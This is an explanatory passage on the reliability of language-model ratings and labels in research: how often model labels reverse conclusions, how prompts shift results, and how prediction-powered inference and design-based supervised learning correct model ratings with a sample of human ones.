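Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, it missed the difference 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. High accuracy reduced the risk, but on one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

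Error rates were highest for results near the threshold of significance, where a tiny change in the data can decide whether a result is significant. A second set of human labels would presumably have changed some of the same results. Most of the comparisons also came from splitting texts by keyword instead of from a published hypothesis, and all of the labels were categories, not stars. The 31% is therefore not an estimate of how many published findings about ratings would change, but it is high enough to make a single model and prompt a poor basis for a conclusion.

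Yang and Wang tested two published findings. In the first, a randomised trial with 5,494 pupils, human graders' scores showed that a reading programme had improved argumentative writing by 0.44 on the study's scale. When eight language models scored the writing instead, the estimated improvement ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human estimate, although its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, compared with 0.73 for the best-correlated model. All eight estimates were below the human one, so averaging them would not have corrected the error.

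The second finding was that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news and blames outside forces for bad news. The conclusion depended on the choice of model, since labels from some models reproduced this pattern while labels from others suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

The choice of prompt can similarly change a simple share. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model from the Mistral family labelled people's stance on abortion. It labelled 37.1% "against" with a prompt that stressed safety and 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share in the human labels was 67.5%. The paper recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt, which would have revealed the instability here. But two prompts that agree can still both be wrong, so the comparison does not replace human labels.

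*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring the stability of labels by inter-prompt reliability, which is the agreement between labels from pairs of prompts that mean the same thing. For star ratings, repeating the final calculation with the ratings from each prompt would be more useful. If product A leads product B by 0.3 stars with one prompt and trails it with another, the ratings cannot support a claim that either product is better.

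Researchers who try many combinations of model and prompt can also pick the one that gives the result they want. Even with only their seven best models, Baumann and colleagues could find a combination that produced a false difference in 70% of the comparisons where no real difference existed. They advise researchers to fix the combinations in advance and report the results of all of them.

### Combining model and human ratings

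A user who has human ratings for a random sample of the texts can combine them with the model's ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. To estimate the average human rating, it takes the mean model rating of all the texts and adds the mean difference in the sample, human rating minus model rating.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 survey comments an average of 3.70 stars. For a random 200 of them, the authors' own ratings are an average of 0.30 stars higher than the model's, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0. The combined estimate and its margin are:

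3.70 + 0.30 = 4.00 stars

1.96 × 1.0 / √200 ≈ 0.14 stars

The 200 human ratings could also give an estimate on their own. If their standard deviation is 1.3, the estimate's margin of error is 1.96 × 1.3 / √200 ≈ 0.18 stars. Reducing that to 0.14 without the model would take about 200 × 1.3² = 338 human ratings, so using the model saves about 138 human ratings.

This calculation treats the 3.70 as exact, which is right if the user only wants to describe these 10,000 comments. If the comments are a sample from a larger group of customers, this adds a little uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 1.2 for the model's ratings, the margin rises from 0.139 to 0.141.

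Without the human ratings, the user would report 3.70 with a margin of about 0.02, which is precise but wrong. In 50 repetitions in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, none of the 95% intervals based on uncorrected model scores contained the true average.

The combination is better than the human ratings alone only if the gaps vary less than the human ratings do. This happens when the human average rises by more than half a star for each star in the model's rating. The baseball ratings meet this condition, since the fans' average rose by about 0.74 points per model point. If the user first corrected the model's ratings with a straight line fitted on other labels, the gaps would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the fans' ratings. With that correction, 200 fans' ratings would be about as informative as 600 without the model.

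Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in the same year, extends the idea to samples that are not evenly random and to analyses other than averages. Each text receives an adjusted rating. For a text without a human rating, it is simply the model's. For a text with one, it is:

model rating + (human rating − model rating) / π

Here π is the probability that the user chose that text for human rating. Suppose the user rated one in ten of the texts that the model considered negative. If the model gave 2 stars to one of these reviews and its author gave 3, the adjusted rating is 2 + 1 / 0.1 = 12 stars. This is meaningless as a rating of one review, but the review also represents nine others without a human rating, so the average over all the texts is correct. The user can then analyse the adjusted ratings like ordinary data, for example to compare products or follow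 a trend. If every text is equally likely to be chosen, the average is the same as in the example above.

The method works even if the model's errors are large and differ between groups. As Baumann and colleagues explain, its main requirement is that every text had a known, nonzero chance of receiving a human rating. A sample made up of customers who answered a follow-up email does not meet this requirement.

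Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found false differences in 30% to 40% of the comparisons where no real difference existed. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate fell to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced it to the intended level, but the share of real differences they missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

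Wider margins of error are no reason to avoid the correction, because the narrow margins of the uncorrected ratings were never justified. A few hundred human ratings are often too few to detect a small difference between groups. The combined estimate is most useful for an overall average, where all the human ratings help to measure a single gap between the model's ratings and human ones. Many small comparisons may require more human ratings than the project can afford, and it is then sensible to report fewer of them.

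### When the model or the texts change

A new model version can shift every rating, as happened with the Brazilian essays. The user can measure the shift without new human ratings by running both versions on the same few thousand texts and comparing the averages. The user can then check on the original test set which version's ratings are closer to the human ones. Saving the test texts, their human ratings and the old version's answers makes these comparisons possible.

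To detect a change in how people write or use the stars, the user needs human ratings of new texts, not just old ones. By the formula given earlier, the user could detect a shift of about 0.2 stars or more with 100 new ratings. A company that tracks satisfaction monthly could collect 30 or 40 ratings a month and examine them each quarter.

These checks depend on good records. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises researchers to record the model version and the prompt text, because small changes in either can alter the output. The record should also include the program that converts the model's answer into a number. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed social science papers that use language models and found only four that described this conversion.
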